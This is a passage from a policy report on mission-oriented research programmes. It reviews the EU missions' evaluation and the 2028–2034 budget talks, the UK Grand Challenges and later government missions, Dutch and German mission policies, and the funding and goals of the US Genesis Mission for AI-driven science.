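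In a resolution of 11 March 2025 on the programme as a whole, the European Parliament also called for further examination of the missions. The Commission noted both sets of suggestions when it replied that April but did not commit to either. It said only that the work programmes for the last three years of Horizon Europe would include further mission activities.

The interim evaluation, published the same month, is the most detailed assessment so far. The evaluators used data from the missions' own secretariats, the 2024 expert report and a public consultation, and found that mission projects involved the public more than other projects did. Citizens or end users had helped to design 67% of mission projects, compared with 49% across the programme. But the evaluators also found that the governance was still too complex, and that the missions fitted poorly with the partnerships and were hard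 to distinguish from the rest of the main work programme. The last finding is perhaps the most damaging, because the law defines a mission by its ability to achieve something that individual projects could not.

The evaluation also found that the monitoring system was still unfinished more than three years after the launch. The Horizon Europe law had required the Commission to specify indicators and milestones for each mission. There was also no systematic data on how much outside money the missions had attracted. The secretariats supplied totals for the living labs and adaptation regions but had not published lists, so outsiders could not check them.

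About 52% of respondents to the consultation thought that creating the missions had strengthened the impact of European research at least somewhat, but only 20% were satisfied with the missions' progress towards their objectives. Another 12% were dissatisfied, and the remaining two-thirds or so were neutral or had no opinion. People who answer such consultations often have a stake in the funding, so these figures don't measure wider public opinion. Even many people who follow the programme closely apparently could not yet tell whether the missions were working.

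The missions had produced only 33 peer-reviewed publications at the time of the evaluation. By January 2026 they had produced 206, about 1% of the Horizon Europe total, although they had received nearly 5% of the money. They had also produced 284 new products, processes and methods. The low share of publications is not necessarily a failing, since the missions were supposed to put research into practice. But it means that if they miss their targets, they can't be defended on the grounds that they produced a lot of science.

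The European Court of Auditors, the EU's independent auditor, has so far examined subjects close to the missions. In a special report on Europe's Beating Cancer Plan, a wider policy than the cancer mission, it found uncertain funding, overlapping projects and few measurable targets, according to Table.Media's *Fighting cancer* (2026). The court plans a report for 2027 on how Horizon Europe is governed, which could show whether the complaints of 2023 and 2025 still apply.

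### The proposal for 2028 to 2034

Horizon Europe ends in 2027, three years before the missions' deadline, so their final years depend on a budget that politicians are still negotiating. In July 2025 the Commission proposed a successor with the same name, which would run from 2028 to 2034 with a budget of €175 billion, about twice the current one. It would have four pillars: science, competitiveness and society, innovation, and the European Research Area, which aims to let researchers and knowledge move freely between countries.

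The missions would come under the second pillar, in its section on society, alongside research on other global problems and the New European Bauhaus, a scheme for improving buildings and neighbourhoods. The pillar's competitiveness section covers clean industry, health, digital technology and defence, and is closely tied to a new European Competitiveness Fund. The Commission's budgets for the pillars are only indicative, and it could adjust them each year, so the missions would stay in the programme without a guaranteed budget.

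The European Court of Auditors commented on the proposal in *Opinion 02/2026* (2026), issued on 12 January 2026, according to ERA Portal Austria's *European Court of Auditors issues opinions on ECF and Horizon Europe* (2026). The auditors did not assess the missions themselves, but several of their criticisms apply to them. They thought most of the proposed indicators measured outputs, such as the number of companies supported, and were not enough for judging performance. Counting signed climate contracts has the same weakness. They also complained that the EU still had no agreed definition of the value it adds beyond what member states could do alone. Without one, the Commission can't easily show that a city achieved more through an EU mission than it would have with national money.

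The auditors also questioned one of the "moonshots" that the Commission listed alongside its proposal, the goal of making Europe the first to supply electricity from nuclear fusion to the grid by 2034. They pointed out that the end of the project to build ITER, a large experimental fusion reactor in France, had slipped by 17 years to 2059. Another design might produce electricity sooner, so the delay doesn't rule out 2034. But it seems very unlikely that the date was based on an estimate of how long the work would take.

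The Council and the Parliament had both asked for the auditors' opinion and will decide how much of it to adopt. In the first half of 2026, during Cyprus's presidency of the Council, national governments agreed a partial position that left the budget for later. According to The Brussels Times' *EU members' Horizon Europe plan reveals dual-use focus, simplified funding rules*, they kept the four pillars and asked for more detail on the society section and a stronger role for themselves in choosing priorities.

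The European Parliament's industry and research committee voted for a larger budget of €200 billion and a council of at least 30 independent experts to advise on priorities, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation*. The committee kept the four-part structure and approved its position by 67 votes to 1, with 18 abstentions. Innovation Post's *Horizon Europe 2028–2034* dates the vote to 10 November. The full Parliament has since approved the mandate for negotiations with the Council, according to Mediafax's *Șapte programe de finanțare din viitorul buget al UE intră în negocieri*.

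Neither the total budget nor the missions' share of it is settled. Every member state must agree to the EU's seven-year budget, and the Parliament must consent. The Council hopes for a deal by the end of 2026, which would leave 2027 to pass the detailed laws and allow funding to continue without a break in January 2028. If the talks overrun, the gap in funding would come just when cities need to build most of what they have planned.

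## The UK Grand Challenges and the missions that followed

Britain had national missions before the EU did. In November 2017 Theresa May's Conservative government published an Industrial Strategy built around four Grand Challenges, and during 2018 it gave them missions with target dates between 2030 and 2040. Boris Johnson's government dropped the strategy in 2021. Labour came to power in 2024 with five missions for the whole of government, and in July 2026 Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister and set his own priorities. Britain has had six prime ministers, including May, since she announced the first missions, and the earliest target date is still more than three years away.

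### Four challenges, five missions

The four Grand Challenges were broad and largely commercial. For example, the UK government promised to "maximise the advantages for UK industry" from a worldwide shift to clean growth. According to its *Industrial Strategy white paper*, ministers chose the challenges on the advice of leading scientists and technologists.

The table shows the missions that followed. The wording of the AI and clean growth missions comes from *The UK industrial strategy*, a summary by the law firm Mills & Reeve. The budgets come from *UK Research and Innovation’s management of the Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund* (2021) by the National Audit Office (NAO), which examines public spending for Parliament.

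| Grand Challenge | Mission | Date | Challenge Fund budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and data | Use data, AI and innovation to transform the prevention, early diagnosis and treatment of chronic disease | 2030 | £302 million |
| Ageing society | At least five extra healthy, independent years of life, with a narrower gap between richest and poorest | 2035 | £607 million |
| Clean growth | At least halve the energy use of new buildings | 2030 | £1,049 million |
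| | One low-carbon industrial cluster by the first date, and the world's first net-zero cluster by the second | 2030 and 2040 | |
| Future of mobility | All new cars and vans effectively zero-emission | 2040 | £770 million |

Unlike Mazzucato's procedure, the AI challenge started with a technology, so officials had to find a problem for it. They chose chronic disease but didn't say what would count as transforming its treatment. The buildings and vehicles missions are much easier to check, and a government can largely achieve them by banning the construction or sale of anything that falls short.

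### The UCL commission

Mazzucato and David Willetts, the former science minister, chaired a Commission for Mission-Oriented Innovation and Industrial Strategy at University College London. The UK government's *The Grand Challenges* listed the commission among the experts helping to develop the missions. Civil servants worked with the commission on the details, according to Nesta, while teams from several departments drew up delivery plans.

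Mazzucato's influence on the government is hard to measure. In the Industrial Strategy Council's *A challenge led recovery*, she writes that ministers cited her institute's research when they adopted the four challenges. According to a case study submitted to REF 2021, the national assessment of university research, her work "dramatically shaped" a change in public funding that included £1 billion announced in 2017. Universities write these case studies to earn money and prestige. But Willetts, who calls himself a free marketeer, also credits her critique with part of the later rewriting of the Treasury's rules for judging investments.

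The commission published its report, *A Mission-Oriented UK Industrial Strategy*, on 22 May 2019, two days before Theresa May announced her resignation. Research Professional News reported that the commission's chairs wanted a scheme to support general-purpose technologies and a "full and ambitious settlement" in spending reviews. They also wanted the strategy to be central to the economic plans of "this and any future government".

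Nesta worried at the time that departments would just relabel existing spending as mission-oriented. The main research fund did involve some relabelling, but the fund began before any missions existed.

### A fund that came before its challenges

Ministers announced the Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund in late 2016, a year before they published the challenges it was meant to serve. It had £3.0 billion to spend from 2017–18 to 2024–25. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, took it over in 2018.

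The first payments had to go out quickly, so the research councils and Innovate UK, the innovation agency, picked 596 ready-to-start projects, worth £283 million, from competitions they had just finished. The National Audit Office lists these projects outside all four Grand Challenges.

Later rounds were more orderly. In the third, UKRI asked companies and universities to suggest "challenges", meaning problems narrower than a Grand Challenge, such as cheaper nuclear power or better recycling of plastic packaging. UKRI and the business department drew up a shortlist, and UKRI wrote a business case for each challenge on it. Once the department and then the Treasury had approved the business cases, UKRI could invite bids for projects. By January 2021 the fund was supporting 24 challenges and 1,613 projects, from a £24,000 feasibility study of virtual reality to a £111 million battery centre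 in Coventry.

Each challenge was supposed to contribute to a Grand Challenge, but some were only loosely connected to one. A vaccine manufacturing centre came under the ageing society, and one challenge under AI and data aimed for Britain to create 10% of the world's "creative immersive content". These may have been good investments, but they had little to do with the missions on healthy life and chronic disease. Asking industry for ideas was sensible if officials lacked the knowledge to choose, but it also meant that many of the problems came from organisations hoping to be paid to solve them.

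Bidders had to contribute their own money. UKRI aimed to raise £2.8 billion from industry across the whole fund, nearly as much as the public contribution. By January 2021 UKRI had spent about 40% of its budget, while industry had contributed £567 million, or 20% of its target. UKRI still expected to reach the full amount. A company that risks its own money presumably believes in the project, which helps officials who can't judge the technology. But the rule also favours companies with cash and problems with paying customers. UKRI tightened the requirement for the third round, and the share of awards going to small and micro companies fell from 44% to 31%. The NAO thought the co-investment rule was one of several likely causes.

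The NAO's main complaint was that the process was slow. Selecting and approving challenges took 43 weeks in the second round and 72 in the third. UKRI then took another 31 weeks on average to assess a project and make an offer, so turning an idea into a grant took about two years. Officials in the department and the Treasury reviewed the same proposals one after the other. UKRI was also short of staff, and in 2019–20 it took 24 weeks to install a permanent director for a challenge, compared with an average of more than 37 since the fund began. By March 2020 it had underspent its budget by 11%.

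The NAO also found no clear link between the fund's objectives and the results of its projects. The five objectives concerned business investment, research across disciplines, links between universities and industry, collaboration between new and established firms, and investment from overseas. UKRI could meet all five without extending lives or reducing energy use. It had set no baselines or expected values at the start, so it couldn't say how much the fund had improved any of these. Challenge directors rated 16 of the 24 challenges as on course or facing manageable problems, but they were assessing their own work. In April 2021 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded that the fund needed an overhaul, according to TIGA, the video games trade body.

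### Five more years of healthy life

The ageing mission had the clearest numerical target, five more years of healthy, independent life by 2035. The Centre for Ageing Better, a charity that had advised on the mission, called it one of the most significant ambitions for better health in British society. It was also extremely demanding, because gaining five years between 2018 and 2035 means gaining about three and a half months every year. Healthy life expectancy across 20 comparable rich countries rose by an average of 0.4 years in the decade to 2021, according to the Health Foundation's *Healthy life expectancy trends in the UK* (2026). The two measures differ slightly, but Britain was planning to improve about seven times as fast as those countries had.

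In March 2020 three officials explained the mission to an inquiry by the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2020). Rosamond Roughton, the health department's director of adult social care, said the Grand Challenge was about helping businesses sell products for an ageing population, while the mission was about health, though the two overlapped. She didn't think there had been wide consultation before the government chose the four challenges. George MacGinnis, who ran the Healthy Ageing Challenge at UKRI, pointed to a 2016 official study of the ageing population that had involved many people. Neither explained why the target was five years rather than two.

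The health secretary was responsible for the mission. Below him, Roughton led on the Grand Challenge, but no single official ran the mission. Roughton said she did not know how something so large could be given to one person. There was a plan for the commercial side, and the next step for the health side was the government's response to a consultation on prevention. When a member asked whether the government was on track, Roughton replied that "we have gone backwards". She had no plans to report regularly to Parliament.

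MacGinnis had £98 million, about 3% of the Challenge Fund. The rest of the £607 million for the ageing society went to medicines manufacturing, health data and the early detection of disease. Nearly two years after May announced the mission, he had not committed any of his £98 million. UKRI had first planned three large demonstration projects, each covering every aspect of healthy ageing in one place, but companies would not take on that much risk or work so closely with rivals. UKRI replaced the projects with a larger number of "trailblazers", worth about £40 million in total, each of which could focus on a theme such as age-friendly homes or social connections. Another £8 million went to social and design research, and UKRI set aside money for early-stage companies.

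The argument for this portfolio was reasonable. In a review for UKRI, Oxford researchers had found that earlier schemes produced many inventions, but that even the big schemes had generally reached only hundreds or thousands of people. MacGinnis wanted to influence millions within a decade, so he favoured products near the market and better ways to sell and deliver them. He cited a telecare service in Hampshire that used twenty-year-old technology under a contract that paid for results. The Grand Challenge did not fund drug development, which other public programmes supported.

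These projects could have helped many older people while barely changing the national figure. Roughton herself said that much of what affects how long people stay healthy lay outside the health service, and she listed clean air, exercise, housing and work among the factors. In January 2021 the Lords committee concluded that the mission was not on track, according to CLOSER, which coordinates long-running studies of the British population. Janet Lord, the inquiry's specialist adviser, said the target was unlikely to be met without a clear roadmap (University of Birmingham).

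### What survived the strategy

The Johnson government replaced the Industrial Strategy with a *Plan for Growth* in March 2021. A notice on the government's withdrawn Grand Challenges page attributes the change to a changed business and economic environment. Ministers also closed the Industrial Strategy Council, an independent body that had been developing measures of progress on each challenge.

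The Challenge Fund continued because UKRI had already promised the money. The vehicles mission also continued, in a tougher form. In November 2020 Johnson had brought the end of sales of new petrol and diesel cars forward to 2030. Rishi Sunak moved it back to 2035 in 2023, and Labour restored 2030. Carmakers had to plan factories around these dates, so each change caused a public argument. Support for industrial clusters also continued after the strategy ended. In October 2024 a Labour government promised up to £21.7 billion over 25 years for carbon capture projects centred on Teesside and Merseyside. Both policies contribute to net-zero emissions by 2050, a legal obligation since 2019, and companies stood to gain or lose a lot of money from them.

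The target of five more healthy years of life had no law or industry to support it. It reappeared in 2022, when Johnson's white paper on "levelling up" poorer regions promised to raise healthy life expectancy by five years by 2035. That year, ageing was also one of eight missions in a separate life sciences strategy, though five of the eight still needed scoping (NHS England's *Delivery of the life science vision healthcare missions* (2022)). Labour's 2024 manifesto instead promised to halve the gap in healthy life expectancy between England's richest and poorest regions, according to the UK government's *Stay healthy manage my health vision working group report*.

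The 2022 version also changed the measure from disability-free life expectancy to healthy life expectancy. The first, used in May's mission, is the number of years people can expect to live without a lasting condition that limits their daily activities. In 2018 it was about 62 years for women. Healthy life expectancy counts the years in which people say their general health is good. In February 2026 the Office for National Statistics estimated it at 60.7 years for men and 60.9 for women in 2022–24, the lowest since the series began in 2011–13. A decade earlier it had been 62.9 for men and 63.7 for women.

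The gap between rich and poor, which the mission aimed to narrow, has widened too. Men in the most deprived tenth of areas in England can expect 19.4 fewer healthy years than men in the least deprived tenth, and women 20.3 fewer, up from 18.3 and 19.1 years in 2013–15.

The ONS warns that its estimates are less certain because its survey sample has shrunk. Covid explains only part of the fall in healthy life expectancy, since overall life expectancy has barely changed. Most of the fall comes from people reporting worse health, particularly people of working age. The Health Foundation calculates that healthy life expectancy would be about a year and a half higher if people aged 25 to 49 had rated their health as well as that age group did ten years earlier. A programme of better homes and services for older people would not have reached them. The figures therefore show that the funding was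 poorly matched to the target, but not whether the £98 million was well spent.

### Missions for a whole government

Labour's missions were economic growth, an NHS fit for the future, safer streets, clean energy and opportunity for all (UK government's *Next phase of Mission-led government will put working people’s priorities first*). They covered most domestic policy, and research was only one means of achieving them. Making streets safer, for example, depends on police, courts and youth services, and a panel of scientists could not assemble a portfolio for it.

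The intention was to make departments cooperate. The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies Whitehall, worked with Nesta to recommend how ministers should organise themselves, and noted that the prime minister would chair the committees and boards in charge. *Mission driven government* (2024), from the centre-left think tank IPPR, proposed mission councils modelled on the National Security Council, and separate measures for outcomes and for the work meant to produce them. This was close to the "political ownership" that expert reviewers wanted for the EU missions that year. But a mission that depends on the prime minister's attention can lose momentum whenever he is busy, and may not outlast him.

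Attention to the missions wavered early. In an article before Labour's first budget, the Institute for Government described a weak centre of government that had not set out an overall strategy or the trade-offs it would accept. It warned that the Treasury would fill the gap, an outcome the missions were meant to prevent.

In December 2024 Starmer published a *Plan for Change*, which restated the five missions and added six measurable milestones for the current Parliament. *The plans they are a changing*, a podcast from the Institute for Government, discussed what the milestones implied about the missions. The implications are clearest for health. The King's Fund, a health think tank, notes that the health mission's defining measure was healthy life expectancy. The milestone, however, was for 92% of patients to wait no more than 18 weeks for planned hospital treatment. Ministers can reduce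 waiting times within five years by funding more operations, and voters notice the change. But shorter waits for hip replacements do little to prevent illness among people in their thirties. By April 2026 the Health Foundation was calling the health mission "largely abandoned".

The closest thing to a research mission in this programme was the R&D Missions Accelerator Programme. The government announced it in the October 2024 budget with an initial £25 million, and later planned about £500 million over several years. It was meant to fund research on specific problems within the five missions and attract private money. Its purpose resembled that of the Challenge Fund, but it was about a sixth of the size. The NAO had meanwhile reviewed UKRI again. In *Well managed risk taking key to boosting pioneering research and innovation*, it asked the agency to define more clearly the outcomes it wanted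 from its main priorities, much as it had in 2021. It also asked the science department to simplify how the government communicated its priorities to UKRI, which suggests that the five missions had not made those priorities clear to the people allocating the money.

### After Starmer

When Starmer left office, the Institute for Government judged that he had not achieved the "rewiring" of the state he had called for in December 2024. Its *Performance Tracker 2026* (2026) found progress in some areas of public services but concluded that his reforms fell short of expectations. These judgements cover his government in general, and nobody appears to have compared the five missions with what departments would have done anyway.

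Burnham seems to have let the missions lapse without formally ending them. On his first day he ordered an end to rough sleeping and found an extra £340 million for it, but set no date, according to CNN's *Bold pledges, upbeat mood and informality* (Ronald, 2026). He had made a similar pledge as mayor in Manchester in 2017 and missed it, although homelessness there had almost halved by 2024. Ed Miliband, who had led the clean energy mission as energy secretary, became foreign secretary. Burnham also abolished the science department, which was responsible for the accelerator programme named after Starmer's missions, and spread its work across government. Ministers said this would embed technology policy everywhere, according to *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026).

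In September the government set up three taskforces, on the cost of living, public control of essential services, and community renewal (Cabinet Office's *Prime Minister puts public control, community regeneration and cost-of-living at the heart* (2026)). Some of their work overlaps with the old missions on growth and opportunity, but none of the three covers health or crime. The Institute for Government observed that governments had launched many taskforces before and that not all had delivered. Burnham has also promised a ten-year plan. In early November he conceded it might slip to January 2027, then told the Commons it would appear before the Christmas recess on 17 December, according to Fakti's *Burnham’s 10-Year Plan Compared to a Soviet Joke*. A ten-year plan published then would run past 2035, the date by which May had promised five more years of healthy life.

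## National missions in the Netherlands, Germany and the United States

Germany adopted research missions in 2018 and the Netherlands in 2019, before the EU launched its own. Both countries added social goals to their existing research policies and have since given more weight to technologies again. The United States started from a technology, AI, which the Genesis Mission aims to use to speed up research in many fields. President Trump ordered the mission in November 2025.

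### Missions on top of the Dutch top sectors

In 2011 the Dutch government chose nine "top sectors" in which the country was already strong, among them water, chemicals, horticulture and high-tech equipment. Companies, researchers and officials in each sector planned research together, and the government paid a supplement to partnerships that attracted company money. Mazzucato's procedure is meant to avoid starting with a choice of sectors.

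In April 2019 the Dutch government added 25 missions to its top sectors policy, grouped under four themes: energy and sustainability; agriculture, water and food; health and care; and security. The ministries responsible for each theme set the missions, and the top sectors helped write the research agendas. A separate agenda covered key technologies such as photonics and AI.

The main health mission was for Dutch people to live at least five more years in good health by 2040, with a 30% smaller health gap between the highest and lowest social groups. Theresa May's government had set almost the same target for Britain for 2035, and the Dutch version depends just as much on housing, work and diet. But a health minister had signed up to the Dutch mission, which gave it a better chance than a research ministry alone could have. Because each ministry set its own missions, however, the list gave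 little indication of which of the 25 mattered most.

### New money and new labels

In November 2019 companies, research organisations and public bodies signed a covenant worth about €4.9 billion for 2020, with a little over €2 billion of it from companies. The total mostly combined the signatories' existing budgets. Matthijs Janssen of Utrecht University, who studied the policy soon after it began, also found that it relied heavily on the organisations and funding schemes of the top sectors.

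A mission can change what researchers do even when it reuses an existing budget. Suppose a research council spends €10 million a year on the chemistry of plastics. If it moves that money to recycling methods, it redirects research at no extra cost to taxpayers, though some chemists lose their grants. If it only renames the programme "circular economy" and pays the same laboratories for the same work, the mission achieves nothing. The budget is €10 million in both cases, so evaluators have to compare the projects funded before and after to tell which happened.

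A second covenant, for 2024 to 2027, kept the missions but revised them. It gave the circular economy its own theme and added an agenda for digitalisation. In January 2024 the government published a National Technology Strategy, in which it chose ten priorities, including semiconductors, quantum technology and AI, from 44 key technologies.

### Germany's missions and ministries

Germany's High-Tech Strategy began in 2006. The version the government adopted in 2018, the High-Tech Strategy 2025, contained 12 missions. Most were social or environmental, such as fighting cancer, reducing plastic waste and protecting biodiversity, but from the start some were technological, such as building up battery cell production in Germany and putting AI into practice.

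The research ministry led the strategy and paid the Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research to study it. The institute's researchers found that coordination between ministries was often weak and that many missions mainly bundled existing programmes. This is partly because, under the German constitution, ministers run their own departments within the chancellor's general guidelines, so a research minister can't redirect another ministry's budget. For the plastics mission, the research ministry could pay scientists to find out how waste gets into rivers, but the environment ministry was responsible for packaging rules.

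The Future Strategy of February 2023 reduced the list to six missions, covering clean industry and transport; climate, food and biodiversity; health; digital and technological sovereignty; space and the oceans; and social resilience. Teams drawn from several ministries were supposed to manage them. Sharing management was a sensible response to the coordination problem, but the missions were so broad that almost any existing programme would fit one. The governing coalition collapsed in November 2024, before the teams had much time to show results.

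In July 2025 the next government adopted a High-Tech Agenda focused on six key technologies: AI, quantum technology, microelectronics, biotechnology, fusion and climate-neutral energy, and climate-neutral mobility. Health, climate and security research stayed in the agenda as separate fields. Some of the new goals are no easier to check than the old missions. Germany wants AI to generate 10% of its economic output by 2030, though there is no obvious way to measure that share. It also wants to have the world's first fusion power plant but has set no firm date for it.

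Germany has therefore clearly returned to presenting its policy around key technologies. The Dutch shift is only partial, because the missions continued alongside the technology strategy. Competition with China and worries about chip supply gave both governments a reason to change course, regardless of how well the missions were going. The weak coordination may also have mattered, since a research ministry can fund a quantum computer without the transport ministry's help. It is less clear whether much money moved. If the missions were largely new names for existing programmes, the return to technologies may also change little in those programmes.

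### One method and many goals

*Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the executive order in the Federal Register that created the American programme, compares it to the Manhattan Project. However, the Manhattan Project under General Groves tried several ways of making one product, while Genesis applies a single method, AI, to dozens of goals.

The Department of Energy, which runs 17 national laboratories, is building a shared computing platform for the mission. The platform connects supercomputers, government data and AI models, and in some cases laboratories run by robots. In materials research, for example, a model predicts which compound might have a useful property, a robot makes it, instruments measure it, and the model uses the result to choose the next compound. If this works, a laboratory could test far more compounds than chemists working by hand.

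The order required the energy secretary to list at least 20 national challenges within 60 days. The president's science adviser would expand the list, and the secretary would revise it every year. The department published 26 challenges in February 2026. In July, the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) listed 18 for the whole government. They include finding the causes of chronic disease, curing childhood cancers, planning the electricity grid, designing weapons components faster and searching 150 petabytes of space data for discoveries. The president and his officials chose the overall direction, and agencies supplied most of the problems.

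### Does Genesis have an end state?

The order's deadlines are administrative. The energy secretary had 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to show the platform working on at least one challenge, and the first annual report was due in November. The order sets no end date for the mission and doesn't define what would count as completing it.

The Genesis Mission's closest thing to an end state is a target for research productivity. In December 2025 the Department of Energy said the platform was meant to double the productivity and impact of the country's spending on science and engineering within a decade, according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025). The White House announcement in July described the aim as doubling research "output" instead. Productivity here is output per dollar spent, so the two goals are the same only if spending stays constant.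 If spending falls by a tenth, doubling productivity raises output by only 80%, and doubling output requires a 122% rise in productivity.

Neither goal has an agreed unit of measurement. AI could help scientists write twice as many papers without doubling what anyone learns. Patents and new drugs are better measures for some fields, but they would not capture a discovery about distant galaxies. The order calls for the energy secretary to report on "measurable scientific advances" but does not specify a measure or a baseline.

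Some Genesis projects have much clearer targets. The largest, on nuclear energy, aims to halve the time it takes to develop reactors and the cost of operating them, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects*. A team in San Diego plans to make a database of RNA structures five times larger, and a project led by Fermilab, a physics laboratory near Chicago, aims to cut some chip design work from months to minutes (ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*). Other challenges, such as deepening the country's understanding of its public lands, have no clear end point.

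Genesis is therefore a method and a shared facility with a few mission-like parts. Its approach has value because better tools can help many fields at once, but the programme can't easily respond if AI turns out to be a poor way to tackle one of its challenges. A mission to cure a childhood cancer could move money from computing to a promising drug trial, but Genesis exists to promote computing.

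### What the $5 billion pays for

In March 2026 the Department of Energy invited proposals for $293 million in grants. Teams could apply for a small award of $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months, or a large one of $6 million to $15 million over three years. Winners of small awards could compete for large ones later, which resembles the stage-gate funding Mazzucato recommends.

The Department of Energy announced its first 278 projects on 22 July, the same day as the $5 billion. The projects came from the department's call alone, while the $5 billion was the total promised by more than 15 agencies for awards, data and facilities. Many readers took the $5 billion to be the projects' budget, which the official releases don't support. Skinner, writing for the American innovation policy group SSTI, reported that the awards would share up to $5 billion. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*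 (Stan, 2026) similarly described the sum as funding the 278 projects, which the department had chosen from more than 5,000 applications.

The department gave no total for the 278 awards, but the terms of the call allow a rough estimate. ExecutiveGov lists only two large projects announced before October, including the $60 million nuclear project. If nearly all the other awards were small, they would total $140 million to $210 million, and the whole group would cost perhaps $200 million to $300 million, or about a twentieth of the headline figure. Twelve more large awards in October added $159 million. By then the programme had 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

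Much of the rest of the $5 billion comes from other agencies. GovCon Wire's *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission* lists $380 million from the National Science Foundation (NSF) for 20 automated laboratories, and up to about $180 million more for data. The Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, expected to commit over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and $1.3 billion in 2027, though Congress had not yet approved a budget for 2027.

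As in the Netherlands, it is hard to tell new money from relabelled money, but here the sums are larger. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee that the $5 billion would come from the NSF, NASA and other agencies, and that federal research funding overall would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Some of the work may be new, but agencies will have to pay for it from budgets that the administration wants to shrink.

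Riddle's *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science* describes the effect on one laboratory. Farren Isaacs, a synthetic biologist at Yale, learned in January 2026 that the government was ending the programme that funded a grant he had hoped to renew. His group already used AI to design genomes, so he wrote a successful proposal for Genesis. A biologist with no use for AI would have found it much harder to replace the money.

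### The October summit

On 8 October 2026 Trump hosted a science summit at the White House, where his administration announced initiatives worth more than $6 billion. IANS's *Trump unveils $6 billion US science push* lists the main items:

| Initiative | Value | Who provides it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and technical support for Genesis | $2.4 billion | 11 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google |
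| Virtual models of cells and biological systems | $1.8 billion | National Institutes of Health, Department of Energy and Biohub |
| Scientific computing and training | $1 billion | Universities, industry and the state of Georgia |
| Multidisciplinary research teams outside the usual institutions | Over $310 million | Industry and philanthropy |
| A competition to build fault-tolerant quantum computers | $215 million | Department of Energy |
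| Doctoral fellowships combining AI with science and engineering | $100 million | Federal government |

The quantum competition is the most like a mission, because engineers can test whether a machine is fault-tolerant and solves scientifically relevant problems. The largest item is mostly a donation of products and services. Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI systems run on, promised $1 billion of it. The donation is also a form of marketing, since researchers who learn to work with a company's chips or models may well become its customers. It can still be useful to science, but donated computing time doesn't pay for other research expenses, such as technicians' salaries.

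The Mother Jones report *Trump calls on AI to speed up science* (2026) noted that Trump gave science and technology medals at the summit to several technology executives who had contributed, personally or through their companies, to him or to Republican causes. Other critics focused on the size of the new federal programmes. Nadworny (2026) reported in *After his university cutbacks, Trump announces $100 million for STEM researchers* that the administration had cancelled or paused more than $11 billion in university research funding over two years. Noam Ross, who helps run a project that tracks these grants, compared the fellowships to planting a tree where someone had just burned down a forest.

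### The case for Genesis

The administration argues that American science has become less productive and that more money alone won't fix it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) says that progress has stalled since the 1990s despite soaring budgets, that fewer new drugs win approval and that the same results now take more researchers. The claim about researchers has good support in some fields, including computer chips. The claim about drugs is weak, since American regulators approved 50 new drugs in 2024, compared with 18 in 2007. But the cost of developing each drug has risen a great deal, and AI might help reduce it.

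Darío Gil, who directs Genesis, adds that the United States must keep ahead of China and has little time. He says in Liu (2026), *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, that the programme also aims to train tens of thousands of scientists and engineers to use AI. This training may be the programme's most useful part. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist quoted in the same article, thinks the advantage will go to the country that spreads AI most widely through research and industry. Spreading AI in this way is close to what Ergas called a diffusion-oriented policy.

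Kratsios also wants to change how agencies choose projects. His July report, as described in the White House's *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery*, recommends backing individual scientists over established institutions and relying less on "slow consensus peer review". Researchers who study science funding have made similar proposals for years. The Atlantic Council's *How will Trump’s new science strategy change US research?* welcomes many of these proposals but warns that experiments with funding can't make up for a shrinking budget.

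Few of the critics object to using AI in science. Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under President Biden, told Liu that the $293 million was worth spending, but that Genesis should add to the NSF's work, not replace it. Patrick McCray, a historian of science, also considers the projects worthwhile, but he complains in Riddle that the vision behind them is mainly about economic competition and leaves out much of the social sciences. Kratsios's report mentions AI more than 100 times and climate not at all.

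The 5,000 applications would allow a reasonable test of the administration's claims. Reviewers scored the proposals, so researchers could wait a few years and compare the results of teams that narrowly won with those of teams that narrowly lost. This would show the effect of receiving a Genesis award. To find out whether the AI was responsible, and not just the extra money, the government would also have to give some similar teams the same sum to spend as they liked.

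### The fight over the National Science Foundation

The NSF is the main federal funder of basic research outside medicine, and it supported AI research for decades before the technology made money. In April 2026 Trump asked Congress to cut its budget from about $8.8 billion in 2026 to $4.0 billion in 2027, a reduction of about 55%. This one-year cut would be nearly as large as the $5 billion commitment to Genesis, which covers several years and includes weapons research. He also asked for a 15% cut to the Department of Energy's own Office of Science.

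Congress had rejected similar cuts for 2026 and kept science spending roughly flat, according to Scientific American. For 2027, the House Appropriations Committee voted 32 to 28 in May to give the NSF $7 billion, a 20% cut (O'Toole, *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY27 Spending Bill With NSF Cut*). In November the leaders of the Senate's committee proposed a modest increase instead (McKenzie 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*).

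Neither proposal had become law by late November. A temporary measure was keeping most spending at 2026 levels until 11 December, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). Democrats had won control of both chambers from January, and some wanted to postpone the decision until the new Congress sat. The cut to $4.0 billion remained a request that neither chamber's appropriators had supported.

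But scientists can lose money even when Congress protects an agency's total. At the July hearing, lawmakers asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that the agency had held up. He said he didn't know the details, and that the NSF had to be "more deliberative" about what it funds. The administration also proposed a rule giving political appointees power over which research proposals receive grants. Kratsios defended it by arguing that too few grants now go to unusual ideas, though it is not obvious why political appointees would recognise such ideas better than scientists do. The temporary spending law blocks the rule, according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026).

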